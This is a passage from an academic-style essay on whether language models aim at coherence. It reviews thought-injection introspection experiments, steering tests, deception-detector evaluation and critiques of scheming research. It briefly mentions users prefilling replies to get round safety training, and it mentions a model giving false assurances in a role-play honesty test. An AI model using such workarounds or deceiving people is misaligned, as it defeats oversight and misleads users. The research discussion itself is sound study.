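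A predictor could give this reply just by noticing that "bread" doesn't fit the sentence. So Lindsey repeated the trial after injecting a pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the forced answer. The text was the same, but the model now often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason why it had thought of bread. Injecting the pattern later, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model seems to have checked the word partly against an earlier internal state, something like a record of what it had been about to say.

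Training may have selected for the ability to disown forced words, since users sometimes write the start of a model's reply to get round its safety training, and developers train models to recover from this. It is less clear that the ability serves an aim at self-intelligibility. In Lindsey's experiment, the internal record affected how the model explained a word afterwards, whereas Gilbert the robot's announcement determined where it went next. Tsui's models could have responded to an unsuitable opening by changing course, but they mostly continued as if it were their own. However, they were different models from Lindsey's and had a different task.

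In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that someone might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Base models often reported an injected thought when there was none, and none did better overall than a model that could not detect injections would. Post-training therefore seems to matter for this ability, although the models also differed in other ways.

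*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) criticizes this design for using yes-or-no questions, since an injection might make a model more inclined to answer yes. Lindsey had tried the same injections with unrelated questions whose right answer was no, and found no increase in wrong answers. That control answers the simplest version of the objection, but with an 80% failure rate, the experiment is still poor evidence that the models have a steady view of themselves.

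### A test between two targets

An experiment can show that a model uses an internal state without showing what the state is for. In the accounts summary, a state might respond to real contradictions or only to unusual combinations of words. To tell two such possibilities apart, Williams proposes adjusting the state to track one more closely, then the other, and seeing which change makes the model more successful.

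A model that names capital cities could rely on the real relation between countries and capitals or on statistics about which names occur together. If it relies on the real relation, bringing its internal arrangement of places closer to that relation should improve its answers more than bringing it closer to the word statistics.

Williams finds part of such a test in work by Chen and colleagues (2023). They located directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then moved a city's internal position toward or away from its true place. Moving it away made the models much worse at naming the country, and moving it closer helped slightly. Williams notes that the researchers didn't try the rival target, word statistics, and argues that they should have scored answers by how probable they were rather than whether they were true, because both models had learned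 only to predict text.

The second reservation matters even more for coherence. In the careless report from earlier, 40% of writers continue consistently and 60% contradict themselves. Suppose a model continues consistently 60% of the time, and researchers find a state they can adjust toward either target. The results might be as follows.

| State | Consistent continuations | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
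| Unchanged | 60% | 0.754 |
| Closer to real consistency | 80% | 1.055 |
| Closer to word statistics | 40% | 0.673 |

If the model's function is to write consistently, the second row counts as success. If its function is to predict text, the third row does, because a lower loss means better prediction. The experimenter has to decide on the model's function before reading the result, and that decision depends on how developers trained the model. Williams's test can then show which internal structure the model uses to perform that function, but it can't establish what the function is.

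Steering experiments avoid part of this problem, because researchers can push a model away from its subject and see what it writes next without first deciding what would count as success. If the model keeps returning to consistent text after being pushed in different directions, and does so by different means, that is evidence of an aim in the behavioural sense. It wouldn't settle whether consistency is the standard by which the model succeeds or fails.

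### Reading goals into behaviour

Researchers who look for hidden goals in AI systems have already met many of these difficulties. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask what would show that a model was trying to deceive someone. A dog, for example, may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. It might expect its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it might have learned that whining opens the door. One can test this by changing what the owner seems to believe and seeing whether the dog behaves differently.

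The restarts in Llama-3.3-70B need a similar test, because "Wait, I made a mistake!" could be a learned reflex to odd text. A better experiment would include cases where restarting would make the passage less coherent and a short note would repair it better, such as in the middle of a table. If the model still restarted every time, a reflex would be the more likely explanation.

Smith and colleagues also explain why goals are harder to identify in models than in animals. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and can then infer its beliefs from its behavior. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A model that leaves a contradiction in its report might not aim at consistency, or it might not have detected the contradiction. Tsui's design is useful because it largely rules out a failure of detection for the errors that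 models correct in a user's message.

Role-play adds another difficulty because a contradiction may belong to the character, which makes it weak evidence about the model's own consistency. In one honesty test, the model plays a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. It apparently treated the prompt as fiction.

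Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe about itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept to that identity when questioned. Its answers were consistent within the conversation but contradicted what it would have said in others. A test of self-intelligibility therefore has to establish how the model views itself at the time, and whether the experimenter's prompt produced that view.

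*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with another chimpanzee, Nim, but when he went through the recordings systematically, he found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

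Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theories and language that assumes the model has intentions. They point out that a model given conflicting instructions about shutting itself down may waver between them. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better might waver in the same way, though people find the shutdown case alarming.

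The experiments on coherence have better controls. McKenzie and colleagues counted restarts without steering and switched off random features, and Tsui changed only where an error appeared. Their prompts can still cue the behavior, as Nim's trainers did. Adding "Wait" to a reply strongly hints that something is wrong. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to get back on track whenever the text went off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. This shows either that the model can follow such an instruction or that the instruction makes restart phrases more likely, but not how much the model tends toward coherence without being asked.

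Studies of models also rarely specify in advance what would count as an aim, much as the ape researchers lacked a clear account of what would count as language. Smith and colleagues suggest getting firmer evidence by studying agents that act as well as write. When a chatbot makes two conflicting claims, it isn't obvious which one to take as its belief. If a coding agent writes that the tests are unreliable but then uses them to decide which changes to keep, researchers can check its words against its actions.
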